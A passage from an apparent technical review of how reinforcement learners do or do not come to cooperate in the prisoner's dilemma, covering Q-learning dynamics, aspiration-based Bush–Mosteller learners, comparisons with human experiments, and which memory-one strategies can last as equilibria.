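The cooperation is also easy to exploit. If the partner of a learner with values of 15 and 5 switches to constant defection, the learner's value of cooperating falls by only 0.2% per round, because each new target still includes 0.8 times the old value. After 200 rounds, that value is about 10, the learner still cooperates more than 99% of the time, and its partner has earned 5 in nearly every round.

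### From stale estimates to oscillations

A learner can also keep defecting because it rarely updates its estimate of the value of cooperating. In another run, Goll and colleagues started the learners at cooperation probabilities of 50% and 48%. The second learner's probability fell slightly faster and soon reached almost zero, so it rarely updated that estimate. Against a constant defector, the first learner's estimated values settle near 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so it cooperates about 27% of the time.

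If the second learner's values were accurate, they would then be about 9.1 for cooperating and 10.4 for defecting, and it would cooperate about 22% of the time. But it hardly ever cooperates, so its value for cooperating stays much too low. In this phase it averages about 2.1 points per round, while the first learner, whose estimates are up to date, averages about 0.7.

The phase ended after about 70,000 steps, once the second learner's value for cooperating had caught up. The second learner then cooperated more, which raised the first learner's payoffs. Since the first learner mostly defected, its value for defecting rose fastest, and its cooperation collapsed. This lowered the second learner's payoff from defecting, so the second learner cooperated even more. The two had swapped roles, and the process repeated with a shorter period.

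At τ = 1, the model predicts lasting oscillations when γ exceeds about 0.75. Below that value, any oscillations shrink and the learners settle at the resting point of 23% cooperation. Above it, any small difference between the learners grows until they reach a repeating cycle of fixed size. This change is called a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. Two learners with identical values would still approach the resting point in the deterministic model, but random choices in the actual algorithm soon make them differ. The γ threshold also depends on the temperature τ.

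### Cooperation that keeps coming back

An ε-greedy learner can't go nearly as long without trying an action, because it explores at the same rate no matter how large the gap is. Yet these learners can also cooperate most of the time, through a process that *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) calls spontaneous coupling.

In their game, two players each have 2 dollars, which they can keep or put into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Each earns 2g if both invest, and 2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets g and the other gets 2 + g. Keeping the money always earns 2 − g more than investing. Apart from the starting 2 dollars, this is a donation game with cost c = 2 − g and benefit b = g.

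Suppose both learners rate cooperation higher than defection. When they occasionally explore, each finds that defecting against a cooperator earns a high payoff, and the value of defecting slowly rises. Eventually one learner rates defection higher and switches. Its partner then earns much less from cooperating and soon switches too. Now both defect in most rounds and earn only 2, so the value of defecting falls quickly. Because they rarely cooperate during this time, the value of cooperating stays close to what they earned when both cooperated. Both soon rate cooperation higher again and return to it together.

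The learners explore independently, but their payoffs depend on each other's actions, so their estimates rise and fall together. Each learner therefore compares the payoff of cooperating with a cooperator to the payoff of defecting against a defector. The relevant comparison, which holds the partner's action fixed, would always favour defection.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove that this can continue indefinitely in an idealised version of the process, where learning steps are vanishingly small and both learners start with identical Q-values. The cycles then shrink to a single point at which cooperation and defection have equal value, and the learners divide their time between the two. The point exists if

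ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

Goll and colleagues used Boltzmann choice, so this condition does not apply to their learners. Geng and colleagues find the same threshold for ε-greedy learners in the donation game, where it becomes 1 − √(c/b). The table gives the threshold for three values of g, and the share of time that both learners prefer cooperation according to Banchio and Mantegazza's equations.

| Growth factor g | Cost c | Benefit b | Threshold for ε | Time preferring cooperation at ε = 0.1 |
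|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 18% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 42% | 97% |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 67% | 99% |

The learners cooperate most of the time because their estimate of defection's value rises slowly and falls quickly. At ε = 0.1, learners that prefer cooperation try defection in only 5% of rounds. Once they prefer defection, they choose it in 95% of rounds and soon learn that mutual defection brings little reward.

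All starting values lead to permanent defection above the threshold, and some still do below it. At g = 1.8, the learners would have to choose at random two thirds of the time to be sure of learning to defect, whereas learners in such studies usually do so 10% of the time or less.

The proof depends on the assumption that both learners start with identical values. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, object that this symmetry guarantees that both learners return to cooperation at the same moment. If one returned well before the other, it would receive the lowest payoff and learn that cooperating with a defector is a mistake. Banchio and Mantegazza acknowledge that their equations can behave chaotically without the symmetry. In their simulations of the actual algorithm, with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, cooperation still recurred when g was large, and the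 formula for time spent cooperating fitted reasonably well, so cooperation apparently doesn't require identical starting values. The proof also assumes equal exploration rates, and *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses simulations to study learners whose rates differ.

### Updating both actions removes the cooperation

Banchio and Mantegazza prove, again for vanishingly small learning steps, that making the updates even ends the coupling. A learner that updates all its values at the same rate learns to choose a dominant action whenever the game has one, even if its partners use other algorithms.

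One way to achieve this is to give the learner, after every round, the payoff that the other action would have earned against the same move by its partner. At g = 1.8, a learner that has just cooperated with a cooperator would receive its payoff of 3.6 and the information that defecting would have earned 3.8. During mutual defection, it would receive the information that cooperating would have earned 1.8 instead of 2. Its value for cooperating would then fall along with its value for defecting, so it would have no reason to switch back to cooperating.

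Both learners end up with more accurate estimates and lower payoffs. In this game, ignorance about the action they didn't take makes learners less rational but helps them cooperate. Each learner could still gain by overcoming that ignorance alone.

### Which outcome survives rare exploration

Simulations can't establish what happens after unlimited play. Economists studying this question often look for stochastically stable states. They calculate the share of time the learners spend in each state over an infinitely long run at a fixed exploration rate, then let that rate shrink towards zero. A state is stochastically stable if its share does not also shrink to zero.

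*Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2021) applied this method to Q-learners that have no memory and count only the current reward (γ = 0). The journal version (Dolgopolov, 2024) likewise derives a formula that predicts from the learning rate and payoffs whether the players will learn to cooperate or defect.

Without exploration, two such learners can remain at mutual cooperation or mutual defection forever. This happens when the reward for each learner's current action matches the learner's estimate and the estimate for the other action is lower. The question is which of these outcomes is harder to leave once the learners occasionally explore.

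Under ε-greedy choice, a single learner can start the move away from cooperation. If it defects while its partner cooperates, it gets the highest payoff and its value for defecting rises. The learner updates only the value of the action it takes, so this value does not fall while it goes back to cooperating. The gains from separate exploratory defections can therefore add up, even if they are thousands of rounds apart. In the most stable form of mutual defection, by contrast, a learner that cooperates alone receives exactly the low payoff it expected, so its values do not change. Both learners must cooperate in the same round to learn that cooperating can bring a higher payoff.

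At ε = 0.001, when two learners are cooperating, at least one of them defects about once in 1,000 rounds. When both are defecting, they both switch to cooperation in the same round only about once in 4 million rounds. As ε shrinks further, the ratio of the first rate to the second grows without limit, and Dolgopolov proves that the share of time spent cooperating falls to zero.

Xu and Zhao extend this result to learners with a positive discount factor and to a wider class of symmetric two-player games, including some with many actions. Mutual defection is again the only outcome that survives in the prisoner's dilemma. They conclude that cooperation between memoryless ε-greedy learners reflects "insufficient learning", and that small but persistent exploration would eventually end it.

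### When Boltzmann choice selects cooperation

The answer can be different under Boltzmann choice, where the chance of trying a lower-rated action depends on the gap between its value and that of the best action. At a low temperature τ, this probability is roughly exp(−gap/τ), so larger gaps make an outcome harder to leave.

As an example, suppose the payoff for mutual defection is 0.5 instead of 1, the other payoffs remain 5, 3 and 0, α = 0.2 and γ = 0. Two learners who both defect value defection at 0.5 and, in the most stable case, cooperation at 0. The chance that both cooperate in the same round is about exp(−0.5/τ) squared, or exp(−1/τ). If they do, each receives 3 and its value for cooperation rises to 0.6, so both now rate cooperation above defection.

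When both learners cooperate, their value for cooperating is 3 and their value for defecting can be as low as 0.5. In that case, a given learner defects with probability of about exp(−2.5/τ). At τ = 0.25, mutual defection ends roughly once in 55 rounds, while a given learner defects from mutual cooperation roughly once in 22,000 rounds. As the temperature τ approaches zero, the learners spend almost all their time cooperating.

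Dolgopolov shows that this result depends on the learning rate. At α = 0.01, one accidental round of mutual cooperation raises the value of cooperating only from 0 to 0.03. The learners would need 19 such rounds before they preferred to cooperate, and any round in which one cooperated alone would lower that learner's value of cooperating. Mutual defection is then the selected outcome. The same happens in any prisoner's dilemma if at least one of the two learners has a low enough learning rate.

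A learner that reacts strongly to its latest payoff can therefore cooperate where one that averages over more payoffs would not. Dolgopolov finds that someone choosing an algorithm for this game would never do worse by setting α = 1, so that the learner keeps only the latest payoff from each action. This result applies to learners whose exploration is fading out. With frequent exploration, such a learner would constantly change which action it prefers.

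The payoffs matter as much. In the standard game, where mutual defection has a payoff of 1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are tied when α is above one third, because the exponent for leaving either is −2/τ. Below one third, the dynamics favour defection. Lowering the payoff from mutual defection to 0.5, as in the example, favours cooperation because it makes defection easier to leave and widens the gap that protects cooperation.

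### Whether the results conflict

The work in this section seems to support three different conclusions: that cooperation between memoryless learners is temporary, that it can recur forever, and that it depends on the choice rule. Different assumptions explain most of the disagreement.

| Work | Choice rule | Main assumptions | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goll and colleagues | Boltzmann, fixed τ | Average updates with a small, fixed α | Mostly defection, or oscillations |
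| Banchio and Mantegazza | ε-greedy, fixed ε | α shrinks to zero; identical starting values | Frequent cooperation or defection, depending on ε and the start |
| Dolgopolov | Either rule | γ = 0; fixed α; unlimited play, then exploration shrinks to zero | Defection under ε-greedy; either outcome under Boltzmann |
| Xu and Zhao | ε-greedy | Any γ below 1; fixed α; unlimited play, then exploration shrinks to zero | Defection |

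The two results for ε-greedy learners with discounting are in the sharpest tension. Banchio and Mantegazza find that cooperation persists when exploration is low and that only heavy exploration reliably removes it, while Xu and Zhao find that even slight exploration eventually removes it. Both can be right because they take limits in a different order. Banchio and Mantegazza hold exploration fixed and shrink the learning steps, which averages out chance events that might move learners from one outcome to the other. Their approximation is guaranteed to hold over any fixed stretch of time, but not forever. Xu and Zhao keep the size of the learning steps fixed and allow unlimited time, so even very unlikely sequences of events occur.

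Neither limit establishes what happens at the values people use. At ε = 0.1, two defecting learners both try cooperation about once in 400 rounds, which is too often for Xu and Zhao's proof, since it relies on such events being rare. To find out which result better predicts behavior at those values, one would have to hold ε fixed and vary both α and run length.

Xu and Zhao's own simulations show that the long run can be slow to arrive. In a pricing game with ten possible prices and a small, constant exploration rate, their learners settled on the competitive price when γ was below about 0.75. With more patient learners, the theorem still applies, but it was no longer a reliable guide to runs of that length. They attribute this to the way γ carries a learner's highest Q-value into every update, inflating the values of actions that earned little. (The resemblance to the threshold for oscillations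 found by Goll and colleagues is probably a coincidence, since the game, the choice rule and the behaviour being measured are all different.)

The Boltzmann results are easier to reconcile. Goll and colleagues used the standard payoffs and α = 0.01. Dolgopolov's formula also selects defection for these values, although it omits the discount factor. Their finding that cooperation is only temporary holds for the game and parameters they studied, but not for every memoryless learner, because a high learning rate and a low payoff for mutual defection can make cooperation the usual outcome at low temperatures.

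For learners that never stop exploring, the share of time they spend cooperating may be a more useful measure than whether they converge to cooperation. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) uses this measure for learners with memory. By the same measure, two ε-greedy learners in the pool game can be highly cooperative however long they run, even though either could earn more in any round by keeping its money.

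## Learners that judge payoffs against an aspiration level

A Q-learner chooses by comparing its estimates of each action's value. In an older family of models, the learner instead has an aspiration level, a payoff it treats as good enough. It becomes more likely to repeat an action if the payoff was above this level and less likely if it was below. Two such learners can settle into mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without remembering past moves, but only if the aspiration level is in the right range and they learn in large enough steps.

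The idea goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike. He concluded from experiments on animals that satisfaction strengthens the tendency to repeat a response and discomfort weakens it, which he called the "law of effect". Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller put this into equations in 1955, and the models are still named after them.

### The update rule

The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache adapted the Bush–Mosteller model to social dilemmas in *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2002). After each round, the learner turns its payoff r into a stimulus:

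σ = (r − A) / M

A is the aspiration level and M is the largest distance between A and any of the four payoffs, which keeps σ between −1 and 1. The learner then changes the probability p of the action it has just taken, using learning rate α:

p ← p + ασ(1 − p) if σ is positive

p ← p + ασp if σ is negative

Macy and Flache studied one prisoner's dilemma in particular detail, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, an aspiration level of 2 and α = 0.5. M is then 2, and the four outcomes have these effects:

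| Own move, partner's move | Payoff | Stimulus | Effect on own probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | +0.5 | Rises a quarter of the way to 1 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | −0.5 | Rises a quarter of the way to 1 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | +1 | Halves |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | −1 | Halves |

Suppose both learners start with a 50% probability of cooperating. In the first round both defect, and because 1 point is below their aspiration level, each one's probability of cooperating rises to 62.5%. In the second round both cooperate, and it rises to 71.9%. In the third, one defects and gets 4 points, which is above its aspiration level, while the other cooperates and gets 0, which is below its own. Both probabilities of cooperating therefore fall to 35.9%.

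Both learners therefore become more cooperative when their moves match and less cooperative when they differ. This is a gradual form of win-stay, lose-shift. Each learner never observes its partner's move, but it can respond this way using only its own payoff.

### Stochastic collusion

Macy and Flache found that two states attract these learners. In a self-correcting equilibrium, satisfaction and disappointment push the probabilities in opposite directions and cancel out on average. If both learners cooperate with probability x, the average change per round is

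(α/2)(1 − x)(1 − 2x − 2x²)

which is zero at x = 0.37. There, the learners make matching moves 54% of the time and mismatched moves 46% of the time, and each earns an average of 1.73, less than it aspires to. Neither settles on an action for long.

Mutual cooperation is the other attractor, a self-reinforcing equilibrium. Each learner gets a payoff of 3, which is above its aspiration level, so each becomes still more likely to cooperate. Once both probabilities of cooperating reach 1, nothing in the model can change them.

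The learners move from the first state to the second by luck, a process Macy and Flache call stochastic collusion. If both start with a 37% chance of cooperating, seven consecutive rounds of matching moves raise that chance above 90%. Such a run has a probability of about 3.6%, so learners who play hundreds of rounds are likely to have one. Some of the matching moves can be mutual defections, which disappoint both learners and so make both more likely to cooperate. Once both are very likely to cooperate, though, almost every matching round is mutual cooperation, and each makes the next more likely. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008) calculated in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* that two learners at 90% have a 44% chance of never defecting again.

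In some of Macy and Flache's experiments, every run ended locked into mutual cooperation. This puzzled Izquierdo and colleagues, because the update rule can bring a probability ever closer to 1 but never exactly to 1. A simulated run that reached 1 must have departed from the model, perhaps through the computer's rounding. They still replicated the main result. They ran 1,000 pairs of learners, each starting with a 50% chance of cooperating, and after 512 rounds nearly all the learners were almost certain to cooperate.

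### Why the aspiration level must lie between P and R

Mutual cooperation can last only if R meets the aspiration level, and mutual defection breaks down only if P does not. The table shows what happens at other aspiration levels when players make no mistakes.

| Aspiration level | Outcomes that satisfy both players | Where learning ends |
|---|---|---|
| Below S | All four | Any of the four, even one player exploiting the other |
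| Between S and P | Mutual cooperation, mutual defection | Either, depending on the start and on luck |
| Between P and R | Mutual cooperation | Mutual cooperation |
| Between R and T | None | Nowhere; both keep changing |

A learner whose aspiration level is below S finds every payoff satisfactory. Cross learning is a special case of this, and such learners drift towards defection for the reasons given earlier. Learners who aspire to more than R find even the payoff from mutual cooperation unsatisfactory, so they move away from it.

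The third row rests on a proof by Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2007) in *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games*. If both aspiration levels lie between P and R, the pair converges to mutual cooperation with probability one. They proved the same for the other two dilemmas that Macy and Flache studied, the stag hunt and chicken (in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both), provided the aspiration levels are below R and above the payoff a player can guarantee itself.

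### Why small learning steps make the escape rare

The proof places no lower limit on the learning rate, but with small steps the wait can be too long to observe. At α = 1/16, each matching round closes only 1/32 of the distance to full cooperation. Getting from 37% to 90% without a setback takes 59 matching rounds in a row, and the chance of that is about one in a trillion. The learners can also get there with some mismatches, since each one does less damage when steps are small, but every route is long and goes against the average direction of learning. Even from 90%, the chance of never defecting again is only about 0.14%, compared with 44% at α = 0.5.

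Simulations by Izquierdo and colleagues support this. After more than two million rounds at α = 1/16, the learners were still clustered around 37% cooperation. The lack of cooperation is the metastable phase here, whereas cooperation was the metastable phase for the Boltzmann learners of the previous section.

Izquierdo and colleagues divide the learning process into three periods. In the "medium run," slow learners closely follow the averaged equation above. In the "long run," they linger near the self-correcting equilibrium, and in the "ultralong run," they reach mutual cooperation. With fast learners, the periods pass so quickly that they are hard to tell apart.

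An averaged model can't predict the last period. When both learners cooperate with 90% probability and α = 0.5, there is an 82% chance that both probabilities rise by 2.5 percentage points and an 18% chance that both fall by 45. The average change is a fall of about 6 points, so deterministic learning dynamics would carry the pair back to 37% and keep it there. In the actual process, the small rise sometimes repeats until defection is too unlikely to interrupt it. Reacting strongly to single payoffs makes a learner worse at estimating averages, but in this model it also makes cooperation reachable.

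### Occasional mistakes

If players sometimes take the action they did not intend, no outcome in these dilemmas is permanent. Izquierdo and colleagues proved that, with such mistakes, the share of time a pair spends in each state does not depend on where the pair started, in any game with two players and two actions.

The damage from mistakes depends on the learning rate and the aspiration level. With an error rate of one in 1,000, either player makes a mistake about once every 500 rounds. At a learning rate of α = 0.5 and an aspiration level of 2, a mistake during full cooperation cuts both players' probabilities of cooperating to 50%, but in simulations by Izquierdo and colleagues the pair soon returned to cooperation. At α = 0.25 the drop is smaller, but pairs that left the cooperative region usually needed many more rounds to return.

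Mistakes matter more when the aspiration level is below P. With an aspiration level of 0.5, α = 0.5 and a start at 90%, about 70% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation and about 30% in mutual defection when nobody made mistakes. With mistakes, mutual defection became the more common outcome, and the simulations suggest that it is the only stochastically stable one. As with Dolgopolov's ε-greedy Q-learners, one player's mistake can start the collapse of cooperation, but starting the move back takes a mistake by both players at once. Here, if only one player cooperates, both become more likely to defect. An aspiration level above P removes this asymmetry, because mutual defection then disappoints both players even without mistakes.

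### Aspirations that adapt

A fixed aspiration level leaves the learner open to exploitation. Against a partner who always defects, a learner that aspires to 2 is dissatisfied with both possible payoffs, 0 and 1, so it keeps switching. According to the averaged equation, it cooperates about 41% of the time. It earns 0.59 per round, less than the 1 it would earn by always defecting, while its partner earns 2.24.

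It also seems unrealistic that experience would never change what a person regards as good enough. A simple remedy is to move the aspiration level towards each new payoff:

A ← (1 − h)A + hr

where h sets how fast it adapts. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, proved that two players cooperate most of the time if their aspirations adapt slowly enough and occasionally receive small random shocks. Their players are biased towards repeating their latest action, however. Macy and Flache's learners have no such bias, so the proof does not cover them, and they cooperated much less when their aspirations adapted.

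Masuda and Nakamura (2010), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, attributed the problem to weak reactions. They replaced the stimulus with tanh[β(r − A)], where β is the learner's sensitivity to the gap between the payoff r and the aspiration level A, and let the stimulus act at full strength (α = 1). At β = 3, a payoff 1 point below the aspiration level gives a stimulus of −0.995, so the learner almost certainly switches. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, pairs learned to cooperate in most rounds within 100 rounds if β was above about 2.7 and h was small. This result largely held with a 10% error rate.

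Such a pair can recover from a slip. Suppose, for example, that β = 3, h = 0.3, and both players have cooperated for so long that they aspire to a payoff of 3.

1. One player defects by accident and gets 5, which raises its aspiration level to 3.6. The other gets 0, and its aspiration level falls to 2.1.
2. The first player is satisfied and defects again. The second is dissatisfied and switches to defection. Both get 1.
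3. Since 1 is below both aspiration levels, both players switch back to cooperation.

If h were above two thirds, the victim's aspiration level would drop below 1 in the first step. The victim would then be content with mutual defection, and the two players would no longer act in sync. When the aspiration level adapted very slowly, with h below about 0.03, it could not settle within 1,000 rounds, so cooperation depended heavily on its initial value.

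Masuda and Nakamura's learners are hard to exploit, but they exploit partners that always cooperate. With h = 0.3, they earned about 1 per round against a constant defector and more than 4.5 against a constant cooperator. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, they cooperated only about half the time and earned about 2.5, although constant cooperation would have earned 3.

Strong reactions may also help because they make a learner predictable. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) points out that exploration can look like random play to a partner, and the rational response to random play is to defect.

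An aspiration level does not make every algorithm cooperative. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (Chasparis, 2025) uses one in an engineering method for agents that receive only noisy measurements of their own payoffs. The agents still reinforce an action when its payoff falls below the aspiration level, but more weakly. The method is designed to reach Nash equilibria, which in the prisoner's dilemma would mean mutual defection.

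### How this differs from noise in Q-learning

A Q-learner also uses its old estimate as a benchmark, but it keeps a separate estimate for each action. When defection yields less than expected, the learner comes to prefer cooperation only if its estimate for defection falls below its estimate for cooperation. An aspiration learner uses one benchmark for both actions, so when defection yields less than that benchmark, the learner becomes more likely to cooperate, even if cooperation has never yielded a good payoff.

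Chance also plays a different role for aspiration learners. Random fluctuations can help Q-learners cooperate by distorting their estimates of what each action or strategy is worth, as in the experiments by Barfuss and Meylahn. Aspiration learners, which keep no such estimates, need their random choices to coincide with their partner's several times in a row. Success then makes them cooperate nearly every time, so little randomness remains in their choices. Under ε-greedy choice, success does not reduce random exploration.

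Both mechanisms depend on the size of the learning steps, because very small steps average out the chance events that lead learners to cooperate.

### How well the models fit human play

In group experiments, people tend to cooperate more after more of the others have cooperated. In some experiments they do this only if they have just cooperated themselves, which researchers call moody conditional cooperation. In *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) simulated 100 learners on a grid to test whether aspiration learning could reproduce this behaviour. Each learner played the prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours for 25 rounds and knew only its own payoffs. The moody pattern appeared when the fixed aspiration level lay between S and P. At that level, a learner that has just defected is satisfied whatever its neighbours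 did, while one that has just cooperated is more satisfied the more of its neighbours cooperated.

The simulations did not produce the pattern when the aspiration level was between P and R, the range in which stochastic collusion works. They therefore support aspiration learning as a description of how people behave, but not the version that leads pairs to cooperate.

Models fitted directly to human choices support the same conclusion. In *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017) collected 4,000 decisions from people playing two dilemmas in groups of four, for 20 rounds each. They compared a Bush–Mosteller model, a Roth–Erev model, which keeps a running score for each action, and two rules that respond directly to what the others did, one of them moody conditional cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two learning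 models fitted best, whether partners stayed the same or changed every round. In a game where people chose how much to pay into a common pool, moody conditional cooperation fitted best with fixed partners and the learning models fitted best with changing ones.

But the best-fitting aspiration level was below the lowest possible payoff in every case. According to the fitted model, every outcome satisfied the players, and a bad result still reinforced their action, though less than a good one would have. Such learners have no reason to leave mutual defection, and people did cooperate less as the 20 rounds went on.

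Other experiments suggest that bad outcomes can make people switch actions. In *Cooperative protection against stochastic losses*, Köke, Lange and Nicklisch (2026) had groups of four play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation reduced either the probability or the size of a random loss. After a loss, defectors were more likely to switch to cooperation and cooperators were less likely to continue. When no loss occurred, both tended to repeat their previous choice. An aspiration level between the good and bad outcomes would produce this pattern, but Köke and colleagues did not estimate one, and they explain the pattern as people judging their choice in hindsight. People may more easily see a visible loss as a failure than a slightly lower payoff.

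Twenty rounds may also be too few. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) had people act as competing firms that chose how much to produce without knowing how output affected their profits. Play became highly competitive within 50 rounds, but production had begun to fall by round 100 and eventually reached levels that served the firms' joint interest. Stochastic collusion would also take time, but these players could see their rivals' choices and profits, and the models Friedman and colleagues fitted suggest that they came to punish and forgive one another.

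The economists Ido Erev and Alvin Roth had drawn a related conclusion about the prisoner's dilemma in 2001. Many people learn to cooperate in the repeated game, although most reinforcement models of the time predicted that they would not. Erev and Roth argued that the models failed because they reinforced only single moves, whereas people can also learn strategies for the whole repeated game, such as tit-for-tat.

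## Which strategies can last when learners remember the previous round

A learner that remembers the previous round can make its cooperation depend on what its partner did. Most of these strategies do not last, because at least one of the two learners finds a better one. The three that can last are always-defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. Only win-stay, lose-shift restores cooperation after a mistake, but learners do not always learn it.

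### Sixteen strategies and two tests

With one-round memory, a learner is in one of four states, depending on who cooperated in the last round. A strategy assigns a move to each state, which gives 16 strategies and 256 pairs. The table lists six of the 16, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the learner defected | Both defected |
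|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C |
| Always-defect | D | D | D | D |

In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) looked for strategies that are the best reply to themselves in all four states. In their model, the players take turns learning, each finding the best strategy against the other's current one. A strategy forms a symmetric equilibrium if both players use it and neither changes it on their turn. Usui and Ueda solved the equations for the optimal Q-values for each of the 16 strategies and found that only the three named above form symmetric equilibria.

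A shorter argument leads to the same three strategies. The Q-value of a move depends on the reward and the next state, which both depend only on the two players' moves in the current round. The previous round therefore matters only because it determines the partner's next move, so the best reply must be the same in every state where the partner is about to cooperate, and the same in every state where it is about to defect.

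Suppose both players use the same strategy and only one has just defected. If the strategy gives them different next moves, one player answers cooperation with defection and the other answers defection with cooperation. But after mutual cooperation, both players make the same move, so each answers cooperation with cooperation or defection with defection. These cannot all be best replies. A lasting strategy must therefore give both players the same move after a lone defection, which rules out eight of the 16 strategies, including tit-for-tat.

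Under the other eight strategies, both players always intend the same move. Whenever the partner is about to cooperate, defecting brings an extra T − R at once, so a strategy that ever cooperates needs a later penalty for defecting. The only way to impose one is for both players to cooperate after mutual cooperation and defect after a lone defection. This fixes the moves in three of the four states. After mutual defection, the players can either keep defecting, which is grim trigger, or cooperate, which is win-stay, lose-shift. Always-defect also passes because it never cooperates and so needs no penalty.

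The argument leaves out exact ties between moves. Usui and Ueda found that tit-for-tat and two other strategies can tie with the best reply, but only at special combinations of payoffs and discount factor. They left open whether two different strategies could form an equilibrium. Barfuss and Meylahn report that, when exploration is rare, only the three symmetric pairs form equilibria.

Remembering two rounds instead of one increases the number of states to 16 and the number of strategies to 65,536. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) extends the analysis to these strategies.

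### Why tit-for-tat drops out

Tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move, is not on the list, although it became famous around 1980 for winning Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Two patient players who use it and never make a mistake cooperate forever, and they are at a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by switching. The test for learners is stricter because the strategy must also choose the best move in states that a cooperating pair reaches only by accident.

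Usui and Ueda used the payoffs T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a tit-for-tat partner has just defected while the learner cooperated. The partner will copy that cooperation in the next round. If the learner retaliates, as tit-for-tat prescribes, the two take turns exploiting each other, and the learner's payoffs of 6, 0, 6, 0 and so on are worth 31.6. If it cooperates instead, mutual cooperation resumes and is worth 40.

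The best reply to tit-for-tat is therefore always-cooperate, and this starts a chain when the players take turns learning:

1. The first player learns against tit-for-tat and becomes an unconditional cooperator.
2. The second player learns against an unconditional cooperator and switches to always-defect.
3. The first player learns against a constant defector and also switches to always-defect.

Tit-for-tat is also not the best reply to itself when learners are less patient. With these payoffs, the best reply becomes alternating between defecting and cooperating when γ is between 0.2 and 0.5, and always defecting when γ is below 0.2.

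### How patient the learners must be

Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift both deter defection, but their penalties differ in length. Grim trigger's penalty lasts forever if nobody makes a mistake, as in the repeated-game example in the first section. For general payoffs, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner is better if

γ > (T − R)/(T − P)

Under win-stay, lose-shift, the penalty lasts one round. A learner that defects gets T, then P while both defect, and then returns to mutual cooperation. It would otherwise have received R in both rounds. Cooperating is better if R + γR > T + γP, or

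γ > (T − R)/(R − P)

When R = 1 and P = 0, this condition is γ > T − 1. The threshold is higher than for grim trigger in every prisoner's dilemma because the penalty is shorter.

| Game | T, R, P, S | Grim trigger lasts if γ exceeds | Win-stay, lose-shift lasts if γ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard payoffs | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1 (impossible) |
| Usui and Ueda | 6, 4, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Barfuss and Meylahn | 1.5, 1, 0, −0.2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
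| Pool game, growth factor 1.8 | 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

In the standard game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium however patient the learners are. Defecting gains 2 points in one round and loses 2 in the next, and any discounting makes the later loss smaller than the gain. The strategy can last only if T + P is less than 2R. A lack of cooperation in studies that use the standard payoffs may therefore reflect the payoffs more than the learning algorithm.

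### Recovering from mistakes

Learners that explore will sometimes defect by accident. Suppose two players have been cooperating and one does so. Under win-stay, lose-shift, both defect in the next round because their last moves differed. Their moves now match, so both cooperate again in the round after that.

Under grim trigger, both players also defect in the round after a slip, but they then keep defecting until both happen to cooperate by accident in the same round, about once in 400 rounds at ε = 0.1. While they are cooperating, at least one of them slips about once in 10 rounds. After a slip, two tit-for-tat players would take turns defecting until another slip interrupted the pattern.

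The table shows how often both players would cooperate in the long run if they explored at a constant rate but never changed their strategies.

| Exploration rate ε | Win-stay, lose-shift | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% | 25% | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 54% | 25% | 7.5% |

Under grim trigger, less exploration makes cooperation rarer in the long run, as it did for the memoryless ε-greedy learners, because the double slips that restore cooperation become rare faster than the single slips that end it. But the first collapse comes later, after about 100 rounds instead of 10, so a short experiment could make grim trigger look cooperative.

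Grim trigger is also rare among learners that keep exploring. Meylahn and Schäfer simulated ordinary Q-learners in 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning parameters and found almost no grim trigger in any of them.

The ability to recover also leaves win-stay, lose-shift open to exploitation. Against a constant defector, a player using it cooperates after each round of mutual defection, which means every second round. With Usui and Ueda's payoffs, the player would average 0.5 points per round and the defector would average 3.5.

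### How exploration changes the conditions

Exploration also changes whether a strategy is the best reply to itself. For win-stay, lose-shift, the new condition comes from comparing what a player gains by defecting now with what it loses in the next round as a result.

Suppose both players are about to cooperate, and each makes the other move with probability ε/2. A learner that defects on purpose gains, on average,

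(1 − ε/2)(T − R) + (ε/2)(P − S)

This is the payoff gap from the discussion of learners without memory, against a partner who cooperates with probability 1 − ε/2.

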